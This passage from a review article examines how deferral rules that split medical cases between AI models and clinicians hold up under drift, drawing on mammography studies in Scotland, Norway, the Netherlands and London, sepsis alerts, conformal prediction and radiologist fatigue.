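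Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and became more willing to flag an exam. Other differences may have contributed, since the original readers were different people who could consult earlier biopsies and reported symptoms, and their decisions affected patients. A list with 50% cancers is also far more extreme than the 14% in the chest X-ray calculation.

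If the case mix affects clinicians' accuracy, P(m = y | x) depends on the deferral rule, and a hospital cannot safely estimate it from an archive of routine readings. Suppose the archive shows that radiologists clear 98% of healthy women. The hospital would expect 20 false alarms among 1,000 healthy women whose exams it defers, but if specificity on those exams were 67%, there would be 330. Adjusting the deferral thresholds would change the mix again, and with it the accuracy that the adjustment relied on. This is a form of the feedback that Perdomo and colleagues describe, but it works through the clinician rather than the patient's treatment.

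### What a simulated clinician leaves out

At any given moment, the simulated clinicians in EDA-L2D and FALCON are as likely to be wrong on an easy case as on a hard one. Real clinicians make more errors on hard cases, which are often the ones a rule defers. Suppose a radiologist is right on 98% of easy exams and 82% of hard ones, and half the exams are hard. A simulation that uses only the average would set the radiologist's accuracy at 90% for both. If the model is right on 85% of the hard exams, deferring them would raise accuracy on those exams to 90% in the simulation but lower it to 82% in the clinic.

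Mou and colleagues checked this simplification by replaying the three online workers' actual answers. For workers 454 and 1004, the recurrent system was 2 to 3 points less accurate than in the simulation, and for worker 54 it was about a point more accurate. Its gains over ordinary learning to defer were similar to those in the simulation (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points compared with 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9), although the gain for worker 54 could be due to chance. But the researchers had derived each accuracy curve from the same 200 answers they replayed, so the system had in effect learned in advance when worker 1004's lapse would come, and there is no reason to expect the lapse at the same point in another session.

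Because researchers know a simulated clinician's true accuracy at every step, they can test whether a method can follow one kind of change and how quickly its advantage disappears under another kind. They cannot learn from simulations how large or regular such changes are in real clinicians, and the benefit to patients depends on both. Before adopting a time-dependent rule, a hospital that records who read each exam and when could check whether its radiologists' accuracy follows a regular pattern and ever falls below the model's.

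## Retrospective studies: thresholds and confidence tested on stored images and records

In a retrospective study, researchers run a model on stored images or records and compare its output with what later became known about the patients. Unlike simulations, these studies use real patients and changes that really happened. Few test a complete deferral rule. Most test a fixed threshold or only a model's scores, so further calculation is needed to work out what the results mean for deferral.

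### A software upgrade that tripled recalls

Researchers tested Mia, a commercial mammography model, on the exams of 55,916 women who attended screening in the Grampian region of Scotland between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia scores each exam from 0 to 1. A score at or above the preset threshold of 0.1117 meant recalling the woman for further tests. The study tested this recall threshold and did not include a deferral rule.

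Mia's developers had trained it on images from four manufacturers, including the one that made Grampian's machines, but had not evaluated it on the particular machine Grampian used. For the 45,444 exams reserved for testing, using the preset threshold would have meant recalling 48.3% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled.

The vendor then set a local threshold using other exams from the same service. The researchers plotted the monthly recall rate for each of the five machines and found a sudden jump on four. Each jump coincided with a software upgrade to that machine. The four upgrades happened on different dates, so a change in the women or the season is unlikely to explain the jumps, and Mia itself had not changed. Under the local threshold, monthly recall rates ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrade and from 23.8% to 38.6% after it.

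The vendor finally set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. With these thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women in the test exams and flagged 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found.

The failure of the preset threshold reflects a difference between sites, whereas the jump after the upgrade is a change over time at a single site. The change affected the model but not the radiologists. The first reader's sensitivity was 85.4% before the upgrade and 87.9% after it, and specificity was 95.1% before and 95.6% after. Mia could still distinguish suspicious exams from normal ones, with an AUC of 0.95 even on pooled images from both software versions.

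Suppose a deferral rule lets the model clear every exam below the threshold and sends the rest to a radiologist. Among 10,000 exams with 67 cancers, roughly the rate in the Scottish test data, the rule defers 1,100 exams (11%) before the upgrade, including 61 of the cancers. After the upgrade, it defers 3,300 (33%). The jump reduces coverage from 89% to 67% and triples the number of exams radiologists have to read.

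The 2,200 extra exams contain at most the 6 cancers that the rule used to clear. If the radiologist recalls 4.4% of healthy women, as the first reader did after the upgrade, the extra readings produce nearly 100 unnecessary recalls. The share of cancers among deferred exams also falls, from 5.5% to 2% at most. Radiologists may read differently when cancers are rarer, as the Swedish rereading study suggests, so their accuracy on the larger set of deferred exams is uncertain.

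The harm would be more direct under a rule like the German one, which lets the model flag the highest-scoring exams on its own, because no radiologist would review false alarms above the upper threshold. A change that lowered scores would be harder to notice. The rule would clear more cancers and defer fewer exams, and the hospital might mistake the lighter workload for success. Google's mammography model also needed a new threshold when British screening sites ran it on current patients, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

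### When the vendor updates the model

Scores can also change when the vendor replaces the model. Larsen, Lee and colleagues ran two versions of the commercial model Transpara on 117,709 exams from the Norwegian screening programme (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, 2026). The exams dated from 2009 to 2018 and all came from the same type of machine, so only the software differed. Transpara scores each exam from 1 to 10, where 1 to 7 means low risk and 10 means high risk. The study tested a prediction model and its score bands, again without a deferral rule.

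The newer version ranked exams better, with the AUC for screen-detected cancers rising from 0.949 to 0.976. The table shows how exams and cancers fell into the score bands. An interval cancer is one diagnosed within two years of a screening exam that had not led to a cancer diagnosis.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exams scored 1 to 7 | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| Screen-detected cancers scored 1 to 7 | 32 of 737 | 10 of 737 |
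| Interval cancers scored 1 to 7 | 61 of 200 | 67 of 200 |
| Exams scored 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Screen-detected cancers scored 10 | 642 of 737 | 689 of 737 |
| Interval cancers scored 10 | 90 of 200 | 89 of 200 |
| Radiologists' false alarms scored 10 | 774 of 3,071 | 963 of 3,071 |

After the update, a deferral rule that cleared exams scored 1 to 7 would have kept its coverage at about 68% and cleared 22 fewer of the cancers that radiologists had found. A more cautious rule that cleared only exams scored 1 would have lost about a quarter of its coverage, because the share of exams with that score fell from 12.2% to 9.0%. The effect of an update on a deferral rule therefore depends on the rule's threshold.

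Totals can also stay stable while the scores of individual cases change. The number of interval cancers scored 10 fell by only one, but 23 had moved up to that score and 24 had moved down from it. Among the screen-detected cancers, 58 moved up to a score of 10 and 11 moved down from it. For 3 of those 11, both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion. According to AuntMinnieEurope, tumour type and appearance did not explain why the new version gave more screen-detected cancers the top score. A hospital that had learned which cancers the old version tended to miss would have to learn this again for the new one.

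The last row of the table applies to any rule that sends exams scored 10 to radiologists. Under the old version, about 11,200 of those exams showed no cancer, and radiologists had raised a false alarm on 6.9% of them. Under the new version, about 11,800 showed no cancer, and radiologists had raised a false alarm on 8.1%. The radiologists' specificity on deferred exams would therefore appear to drop by more than a percentage point after the update, although the images and the radiologists' decisions are the same. A hospital that tracked only deferred cases could mistake this drop for clinician drift.

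### Deferring the cases a model is uncertain about

A team led by Sarah Verboom at Radboud University Medical Center tested a complete deferral rule on Dutch screening exams, described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). For each exam, the model estimates the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate is. If the uncertainty is high, two radiologists read the exam as usual. Otherwise the model decides alone, and recalls the woman if the probability is above a threshold. The team measured uncertainty separately because neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the probability alone does not always show how reliable the estimate is.

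The data were 41,469 exams from 15,522 women. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the women and tested the rule on the other half. The model decided 38% of the exams. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000 exams, compared with 23.9 under ordinary double reading, and the cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The model's AUC was 0.96 on exams classed as certain and 0.87 on the others, so the uncertainty measure separated easier exams from harder ones.

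*Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, by Allegretto, cites Verboom as saying that radiologists also made more mistakes on exams where the model was uncertain. This limits the benefit of deferral, because the drop in the model's AUC overstates the radiologists' advantage on exams they also find hard. Even before any drift, a hospital should expect radiologists to do worse on deferred exams than they did when they read every exam.

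The exams date from 2003 to 2018, but as in the German study, the researchers did not divide them by date, so they did not test the rule under change. The study also found that younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result, so a programme that began to invite younger women would probably defer more exams, even if the model worked as well as before on each kind of breast.

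### Health records over the years

Patient records can change in ways that images cannot, because hospitals and registries revise their codes and forms. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) introduced EMDOT, a method for measuring the effect. For each year (or month, in fast-moving data), EMDOT trains a model on only the data a developer would have had by then and tests it on every later period. The study covers only prediction models and does not test thresholds or deferral rules.

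The researchers applied EMDOT to American cancer registries, two sets of COVID-19 records, intensive care records, liver transplant waiting lists, and chest X-rays. They compared it with the usual practice of mixing all years together and setting aside random patients for testing. The usual practice mostly gave a higher AUC than a developer could have achieved with any model available at the time. This practice was also nearly universal, and none of the 23 papers at one 2022 conference on machine learning for health had evaluated performance over time.

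Performance changed more in some datasets than in others. The AUC stayed fairly stable for about a decade in intensive care, liver transplantation and chest X-ray data. But the intensive care and X-ray datasets give dates only as three-year ranges, which may have hidden sudden drops.

In 1988, the cancer registries introduced a new set of codes for how far a tumour had spread, and models that predicted five-year survival improved sharply. In 2003, the registries retired those codes, and several models that relied on them lost much of their accuracy. Models trained on only the latest four years were the most vulnerable. Those trained on the full history had also been trained on patients without the codes and could use other information.

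Models trained on the full history were generally more reliable as they aged than models trained only on recent data. The exception was a national COVID-19 dataset with 941,140 patients and few variables, where training on the latest four months worked better at every model age. The disease was changing quickly, and there was enough recent data to learn from. Simple models also tended to perform well for longer. For lung cancer, a neural network did better than logistic regression at first but had fallen behind by the time the models were four years old.

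### Ranking and calibration

Zhou and colleagues measured how well models ranked patients, using the AUC and a related measure. If every patient's predicted odds doubled, the patients' order and the AUC would stay the same, but the predicted risks would no longer be calibrated. A stable AUC over ten years therefore does not show that a threshold chosen in the first year still works in the tenth.

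The table compares the two kinds of loss for a fixed threshold, assuming that the scores of healthy women and of women with cancer follow bell curves of equal width. The starting values resemble those of Mia, with an AUC of 0.95 and 12% of healthy women above the threshold. In the second and third rows, every score moves up or down by 0.7 standard deviations. In the last row, the scores of women with cancer move closer to those of healthy women, which stay the same.

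| Change | AUC | Healthy women flagged | Cancers flagged | Cancers flagged after resetting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| All scores rise | 0.95 | 32% | 97% | 88% |
| All scores fall | 0.95 | 3% | 68% | 88% |
| Ranking gets worse | 0.90 | 12% | 74% | 74% |

If the threshold stays the same, the fall in all scores lowers sensitivity by 20 points, compared with 14 for the loss of ranking, and the AUC does not reflect this drop. Resetting the threshold so that it again flags 12% of healthy women fully restores sensitivity. No threshold can correct a loss of ranking, because the scores no longer separate women with cancer from the others as clearly.

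Loss of calibration is thus a greater danger than loss of ranking when nobody adjusts the threshold, and the reverse is true once someone does. The Scottish result is an example of the first case, because the model ranked exams well but would have recalled almost half the women.

A hospital might try to avoid the problem by fixing the share of cases it defers instead of the score threshold. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows why this would work against a uniform change in scores. At a given coverage, the model keeps the cases it is most confident about, so an adjustment that preserves the ranking of cases doesn't change which ones it defers. Recalibration that preserves the ranking therefore doesn't improve the choice of cases at that coverage.

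But the Scottish machines received their upgrades on different dates. For a time, a healthy woman examined on an upgraded machine could score higher than a woman with cancer examined on a machine that had not yet been upgraded. The ranking across all machines could therefore get worse even if the ranking within each machine stayed intact. If the hospital deferred the top 12% of all exams, too many of them would come from upgraded machines, and cancers from the other machines could drop out of the deferred group. The hospital would need a separate threshold for each software version, which the vendor eventually supplied.

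### Whether confidence still picks out the right cases

Many deferral rules use the model's own confidence to decide which cases to keep. After a shift, a model may make more mistakes. Deferral still protects patients if the model assigns low confidence to those mistakes, but not if it assigns them high confidence.

Rabanser and Papernot tested this with selective classifiers, which answer when confident and abstain otherwise. These are deferral rules without a clinician, because the study does not measure what happens after the model abstains. One dataset, Camelyon17, contains images of tissue samples for detecting cancer. Its test images come from a different hospital than its training images, so it tests a difference between hospitals rather than a change over time.

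Rabanser and Papernot compared each classifier with a perfect ordering, which would accept every correct answer before any wrong one. If a model is right on 80% of cases, a perfect ordering gives 100% accuracy at 80% coverage and about 89% (80/90) at 90% coverage, because it must then accept some wrong answers. On Camelyon17 and on artificially distorted photographs, classifiers fell further short of this ideal as the shift grew. They concluded that abstaining no longer isolated the easy cases and that the classifiers became overconfident in wrong answers.

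The gap can widen when overall accuracy falls, even if the confidence scores get no worse. Suppose a model's confidence scores are useless, so it accepts cases at random. If its overall accuracy is 80%, it is also right on 80% of the cases it accepts at 50% coverage, 20 points short of the ideal. If overall accuracy falls to 60%, the gap grows to 40 points. Part of the widening on Camelyon17 may therefore come from lower accuracy alone. Either way, the result is bad for patients because the model keeps more cases that it gets wrong.

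Confidence can be unreliable for choosing which cases to defer, even without a shift in the data. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested models trained to recognise 25 conditions, such as kidney failure, in intensive care patients. The training and test patients came from the same source, so there was no shift between them. Removing the most uncertain cases, as a deferral rule would, should have raised the AUC on the rest. For a model that combined health records with chest X-rays, the AUC instead fell from 0.739 on all patients to an average of 0.705 across coverage levels.

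Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence about the rarer class, here the patients who have the condition. Averaged over the conditions, the model's calibration error was about 2 points for all patients but 49 points for those who had the condition. Removing uncertain cases tended to help least for conditions where the error among patients who had them was high. Training the model to give more weight to rare conditions reduced the error but did not reliably improve deferral.

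A model that works properly can score badly on both measures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a condition. The model gives 900 patients a risk of 2% and the other 100 a risk of 32%, and 18 of the 900 and 32 of the 100 turn out to have it, so the risks are perfectly calibrated. Deferring the 100 uncertain patients sends 32 of the 50 true cases to a clinician, which is what a hospital would want. But the AUC falls from 0.78 for all patients to 0.50 for the remaining 900, because those 900 all have the same score. The predicted risk for the 50 patients with the condition also averages 79 points below the 100% they would be assigned in hindsight.

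A falling AUC among the kept cases therefore does not show that the rule deferred the wrong patients. The danger in this example is that the rule leaves 18 patients who have the condition to a model that gives them a 98% probability of not having it. Accuracy on the kept cases is 98%, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would see no problem.

### Prediction sets at other hospitals

A hospital could use conformal prediction instead of raw confidence to decide which patients to defer. Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible outcomes, and the hospital would defer every patient whose set does not contain exactly one. Two studies from 2026 test whether these sets still contain the true outcome as often as intended at hospitals that did not supply the calibration data. Neither study follows a hospital over time or includes clinicians.

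Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026), in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, predicted death from sepsis using gene activity in the blood. They used data on 936 patients from four studies, training and calibrating the model on three and testing it on the fourth. The model's prediction sets were supposed to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. They did so only 56.4% of the time when the model used 7,660 individual genes, but 91.0% of the time when it used 50 summary scores for groups of related genes.

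The cause was the difference between the patient groups. When Shukla and colleagues calibrated the sets on patients from the fourth study itself, the gene-based sets came close to the 90% target. But the evidence is limited, since one of the four groups had only 35 patients and the models hardly predicted death, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.61. A model that weak can reach 91% only by often listing both survival and death. A deferral rule would send those patients to a clinician, so the summary scores may have made the model more cautious without making it more useful.

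*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted death in hospital for 106,488 intensive care patients at 82 American hospitals (the eICU dataset) and for 58,879 patients in six care units of a single hospital (MIMIC-IV). The training, calibration and test patients came from different hospitals or units.

For one model on the eICU data, the prediction sets contained the true outcome 89.5% of the time, close to the 90% target. For patients who died, however, the sets contained death only 16.1% of the time. Any of these patients whose set contained only survival would have been left to the model instead of deferred to a clinician. As with rare diseases, the overall rate can be near its target despite these errors because few patients die. If 10% of patients die and the sets miss 84% of those deaths, the misses make up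 8.4% of all patients, which is within the overall error rate of 10.5%.

You and colleagues then showed how strongly this figure depends on calibration. They multiplied or divided every patient's predicted odds of death by 4 and recalibrated the sets each time. Neither change affects the ranking of patients, so the AUC stayed the same, and the sets still contained the true outcome for about 89.5% of patients overall. But among patients who died, the share whose sets contained the true outcome rose to 59.3% in one case and fell to 2.4% in the other. A hospital monitoring only the AUC and the overall error rate would not have detected either change.

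Calibrating separately by outcome and level of risk raised the share of deaths that the prediction sets included to 90.8%. But the sets then listed both outcomes for 63.7% of patients, so a deferral rule would have sent at least that share to a clinician.

The main proposal of You and colleagues is to calibrate separately for patients with and without one selected measurement, because hospitals differ in which tests they order and a single calibration may fail patients who lack a particular test. When they pooled the test hospitals, separate calibration brought the groups a median of 1.9 percentage points closer to the 90% target over six combinations of dataset and model.

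Most of the benefit disappeared in the results for individual eICU hospitals, and one model did slightly worse with the method than without it, though that difference could be due to chance. Pooling hides errors in opposite directions. If the sets contain the truth for 95% of patients at one hospital and 85% at another of equal size, the pooled figure exactly meets a 90% target. A vendor could truthfully report that a rule meets its target for all customers combined, even if the rule fails at a particular hospital.

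### What replayed data cannot show

Archives lack some of the outcomes that a retrospective study needs. When a model flags a woman whom the service cleared without a biopsy, the study usually counts the flag as a false alarm unless a cancer appears later. In the Scottish data, 138 women had an interval cancer, and Mia flagged 47 of their exams. A deferral rule would have sent those 47 exams to a radiologist, but radiologists had already read and cleared all of them.

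When the clinical team reviewed some of these exams, it found no visible lesion in 15 and a clearly visible one in only three. It is hard to know how many of the 47 women would have been diagnosed earlier, because a radiologist who knows that a model flagged an exam might look more closely, or might see a normal image and clear it again.

The larger gap is the lack of evidence on how clinicians would have behaved under the rule. In the Dutch study, the radiologists made their decisions when they read every exam and no model chose their cases. The calculation assumes that they would have made the same decisions if the model had removed 38% of the exams from their list. But their workload, mix of cases and expectations would have been different. They would have known that the remaining exams were those the model could not decide, which may make a reader more alert or more inclined to recall.

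Even a small change in how radiologists read the deferred exams would outweigh the differences the study measured. Per 10,000 exams, the rule defers about 6,190, which contain about 53 cancers. If the radiologists' sensitivity on those exams fell by 5 percentage points, they would miss two or three more cancers, while the measured difference between the rule and ordinary double reading is only one. If they recalled one more in every hundred of the healthy women whose exams were deferred, they would add 61 unnecessary recalls, while the rule reduced recalls by only 3 in the study.

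A replay also leaves out how people would respond to a failing rule. After the Scottish upgrade, a deferral rule in clinical use would have tripled the radiologists' reading lists, and someone might have complained within days. Other radiologists might have kept up by reading faster, or grown used to dismissing what the model flagged as suspicious. The stored images show how far the scores moved, but not how long the service would have taken to react or how many patients the rule would have affected by then.

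## Field observations: deployed systems and the clinicians who use them

Researchers tested Google's mammography model twice in the British National Health Service (NHS), first on old exams and then on exams of women attending screening at the time. The second test shows how soon they noticed that the model's recall threshold was wrong. The results do not concern a learned deferral rule, because the model used a recall threshold and was meant to replace the second of two readers.

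### A threshold from 2016 on the patients of 2023

The old exams came from 115,973 women at five screening services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* counts every cancer found within 39 months and reports a sensitivity of 54.1% for the model and 43.7% for the first human reader, with specificities of 94.3% and 95.2%, respectively.

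The researchers then connected the model to two of these services, which cover 12 sites in London, from November 2023 to February 2024. The model scored 9,266 exams, which radiologists read without seeing its output. The researchers had chosen a threshold for each service using historical exams. Because follow-up results were not yet available, they planned to check the thresholds after about two weeks by comparing the model's recall rate with the first reader's. They wanted the model's rate to be at most 2 percentage points higher.

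| Service and period | Flagged by the model | Flagged by the first reader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.5 points |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 points |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% | 7.0 points |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10% | 4.7% | 5.3 points |

At the original thresholds, the model flagged two to three times as many women as the first reader. The researchers raised both thresholds, but at service 2 the model still flagged far more women than they had intended. Service 1 only just met the target, and did so partly because the reader flagged more women in the second period. If the reader's rate had stayed at 3.8%, the difference would have been 2.9 points. The rise in the reader's rate is small enough to be chance, which shows how easily a target tied to human behaviour can move.

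The model still ranked exams well, with an AUC for individual breasts of 0.98 in both the old and new data, so the problem lay in the threshold, as it did after the Scottish machine upgrade. The study suggests three causes for the shift but does not estimate how much each contributed: the services had introduced the newer Selenia Dimensions machine, radiologists had become more specific since 2016, especially at service 2, and the mix of women had changed.

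In the archived exams, the model already flagged 10.9% of the 4,692 taken on a Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% of the 77,840 taken on its predecessor. The newer machine accounted for only 4% of all the exams, so it hardly affected the overall rate of 6.5%. A hospital that checks a model on archived exams should therefore look separately at results from the equipment it is about to use, even if the archive has few exams from it.

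The change in the radiologists matters more for a deferral rule than for a recall threshold. In CoDoC's formula, fewer false alarms by the clinician strengthen the case for deferral at every score, provided that the clinician still finds as many cancers. A rule fitted to the readers of 2016 could therefore leave the AI to decide exams that should have gone to the readers of 2023. The London data are not enough to tell whether this would happen, because lower recall rates may also mean that readers were missing more cancers.

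The poor thresholds harmed no patients because nobody acted on the output. In live use at service 2, the model would have flagged at least 70 more women per 1,000 than the first reader, and each of those disagreements would have needed another human opinion.

A fall in the scores would have been much harder to detect than this rise. The 3,678 exams read under the original thresholds probably included fewer than 30 women with cancers found at screening. With so few, a sensitivity estimate of 90% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so a real drop to 80% could have looked like chance.

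### Women whose images never reached the model

The GEMINI study put Mia, the model from the Scottish retrospective study, into live use in Aberdeen between February and October 2023. Two radiologists read every exam as usual. If they cleared a woman whom Mia had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed her exam. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that routine reading found 106 cancers among 10,889 women and the extra review found another 11.

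Those 10,889 women were fewer than two thirds of the 17,153 who had attended, excluding opt-outs and exams with technical faults. An error in old software ended a mammographer's session after 30 minutes without activity, so the images of 4,992 women never reached Mia. Another 1,260 exams reached Mia but fell outside its intended use, which requires, for example, exactly one image for each of the four standard views.

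The software error seems to have affected women more or less at random. Radiologists found 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women in the affected group and 10.3 in the other. Exclusions based on the images are less likely to be random, because whatever makes a woman need an extra view may also affect how hard her exam is to read. Google's model has similar exclusions, including for breast implants. The reading totals in the NHS study imply that about 7% of women would still have needed two human readers for such reasons.

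Under a deferral rule, all of these women would go to a clinician without the rule ever comparing the clinician with the model. Suppose a rule normally keeps 60% of exams for the model and defers 40%. If 36% of exams bypass the model, as in Aberdeen, and the rule treats the rest as before, coverage drops to 38% and radiologists read 62% of all exams. The rule's log would still show a 40% deferral rate, because it contains only the exams that reached the rule.

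The mix of deferred exams also changes. Suppose 10 women in every 1,000 have cancer and the rule normally defers 9 of them. Cancers then make up 2.3% of the exams that radiologists read. When 36% of exams bypass the model, many more cancer-free exams are deferred too, and the share drops to 1.5%. The Swedish rereading study and the galaxy experiment both suggest that readers respond to such changes, though in different directions.

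GEMINI also shows how hard it can be to recalibrate a system in practice. Mia's vendor advised recalibration before the study began, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the researchers used thresholds from an earlier retrospective study in the same region. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect natural variation or a change in the machines' software before the study started.

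During the study, the service paused all hardware and software changes to its mammography machines. That protected the results from one known source of drift, but a screening programme cannot pause these changes for years. The good results therefore apply to a more stable setting than most deployed rules would have.

The radiologists' results had also changed. In routine reading they found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 8.0 in the earlier study, while recalling fewer women (4.5%, down from 5.0%). De Vries and colleagues note that cancer may have been more common, perhaps because the pandemic had delayed screening. They also suggest that radiologists may have read differently because they knew about the study. If so, a deferral rule fitted to trial readings could overestimate how well the same radiologists read after the trial ends.

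### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after nurses reported that there were too many alerts. The hospital had admitted its first patient with COVID-19 three to four weeks earlier. The alert came from the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked those reports in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* by calculating how often the model would alert at 24 hospitals in four health systems. They used the same threshold at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

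| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The nurses were right about the volume of alerts. Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 43% more alerts than three weeks before it, even though they had 35% fewer patients.

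There are two published explanations for the alerts at Michigan. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call them spurious and say that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept drift, since a fever was now more often caused by a virus. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations and that the remaining patients were sicker on average. Under this explanation, the change would be covariate shift, and many of the alerts could have been correct.

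The cancelled operations can explain only part of the rise. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The increase from 14% to 21% must come from patients who were sicker or whose data resembled sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their data cannot show which.

The two explanations call for different responses. If the patients were truly at higher risk of sepsis, a rule that sent more of them to a clinician would be working correctly, and the hospital's problem would be a shortage of staff. If fever had become a poor sign of bacterial sepsis, the hospital would need to refit the rule or retrain the model. Wong and colleagues note that even correct alerts may have had limited use, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

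Like a deferral rule, a sepsis alert uses a threshold on a score to determine which patients a clinician is asked to look at. The main difference is that a patient without an alert still has nurses and doctors who may recognise sepsis on their own, while a patient whom a deferral rule does not refer to a clinician has only the model's decision.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluates a model on 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of them with sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and gave six false alerts for every true one. Such a model adds to ordinary care when it is used as an alert. If it were used as a deferral rule with the same threshold, its coverage would be about 86%, but the cases it kept would include roughly 400 of the patients with sepsis.

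When Michigan paused its alerts, clinicians went back to recognising sepsis without them, but a hospital that switches off a deferral rule has to find clinicians for every case the model had been deciding, possibly during the crisis that made the rule fail. The hospital may also learn of the failure later, since nurses can complain about alerts they receive but not about patients the rule never sends them.

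No model in these deployments cleared a patient alone. Systems that report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist come closer to a deferral rule. So does DERM, which assesses skin lesions, when it clears a lesion without a dermatologist. A safety record for such a system needs follow-up of the patients it cleared, broken down by period and software version. Suppose a system detects 99% of cancers under one version and 90% under the next. If nine tenths of the cancers on record date from before the update, the pooled detection rate is 98.1%, which would badly mislead a hospital about to install the current version.

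### Accuracy over the day and the week

The strongest evidence that clinicians drift within a day comes from the workshop study that Mou and colleagues cite. Radiologists' specificity fell by 11 points during the morning, then rose back to 81.39% by mid-afternoon, close to its early-morning level. Their sensitivity to cancers did not change significantly.

These figures come from test sets in which a third of the women had cancer, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The study compared 197 assessments made at different times instead of following individual radiologists through a day. It adjusted for experience and specialist training, but the people who read in the late morning may have differed in other ways.

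Differences in routine screening are much smaller. *Time of day and mammographic reader performance* reports that radiologists in the Norwegian programme flagged 4.9% of exams before lunch and in the early afternoon, and at most 4.4% in the evening. Predicted sensitivity fell gradually through the day while specificity rose. This pattern looks more like a growing reluctance to flag exams than a declining ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue, which would tend to lower both measures.

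*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) examined the order of exams within a reading session in 2.9 million Norwegian readings from 2012 to 2018. Correct flags and false alarms both became less common later in a session, even after adjusting for the time of day, the weekday and differences between radiologists. This suggests that the number of exams already read itself affects radiologists' decisions, as the FALCON simulations assume.

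American data suggest the opposite, at least for one group of readers. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* describes a study of nearly 100,000 exams from 12 offices in Rhode Island. When radiologists with five years of experience or less read tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in layers, their odds of recalling a woman rose by 11.5% with every hour. At that rate, a radiologist who recalls 9% of women at nine in the morning would recall about 13% at one in the afternoon.

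Radiologists reading prostate scans also gave slightly more suspicious scores as the day went on. In *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting*, Becker, Woo and colleagues (2024) analysed 35,004 interpretations by 26 radiologists. The average score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose by 0.005 per hour, or 0.05 over a ten-hour day. An effect this small would rarely change which decision-maker is better for a patient.

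The corrected text of *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection* (Huhtanen et al., 2023) reports no significant increase in errors on evening or night shifts compared with the day, although residents (doctors in specialist training) made more errors at night than on other shifts. It also reports that 18% of missed diagnoses fell between three and five in the afternoon, which Huhtanen and colleagues attribute to fatigue. That figure means little without the share of readings made in those two hours. If specialists did a quarter of their reading then, 18% of the misses would be fewer than expected.

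Health Imaging's *Workload fatigue is harming radiology residents' reporting* describes a study of 117,402 reports that residents at University Hospital Basel wrote between 2017 and 2020. The residents' drafts resembled the final reports less closely as the day and the week went on, which the researchers suggest was due to fatigue. But the drafts would also differ more from the final reports if senior radiologists edited more thoroughly on Fridays, or if cases were harder late in the week.

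A rule fitted to a clinician's average accuracy accounts for none of these patterns, but the routine data suggest that this often makes little difference. A half-point change in the share of exams a radiologist flags will seldom push their accuracy below the model's. It could matter more with inexperienced readers, if the Rhode Island figures hold elsewhere.

Using a fatigue pattern from another hospital may be worse than ignoring fatigue. A rule based on the Rhode Island pattern, in which false alarms increase as the day goes on, would send fewer exams to radiologists in the afternoon to avoid unnecessary recalls. In Norway, false alarms became rarer and missed cancers more common, so that adjustment would target the wrong type of error.

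### Endoscopists after working with AI

The AI itself may also change the clinicians who use it. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examines how well doctors who had become used to such a system performed without it.

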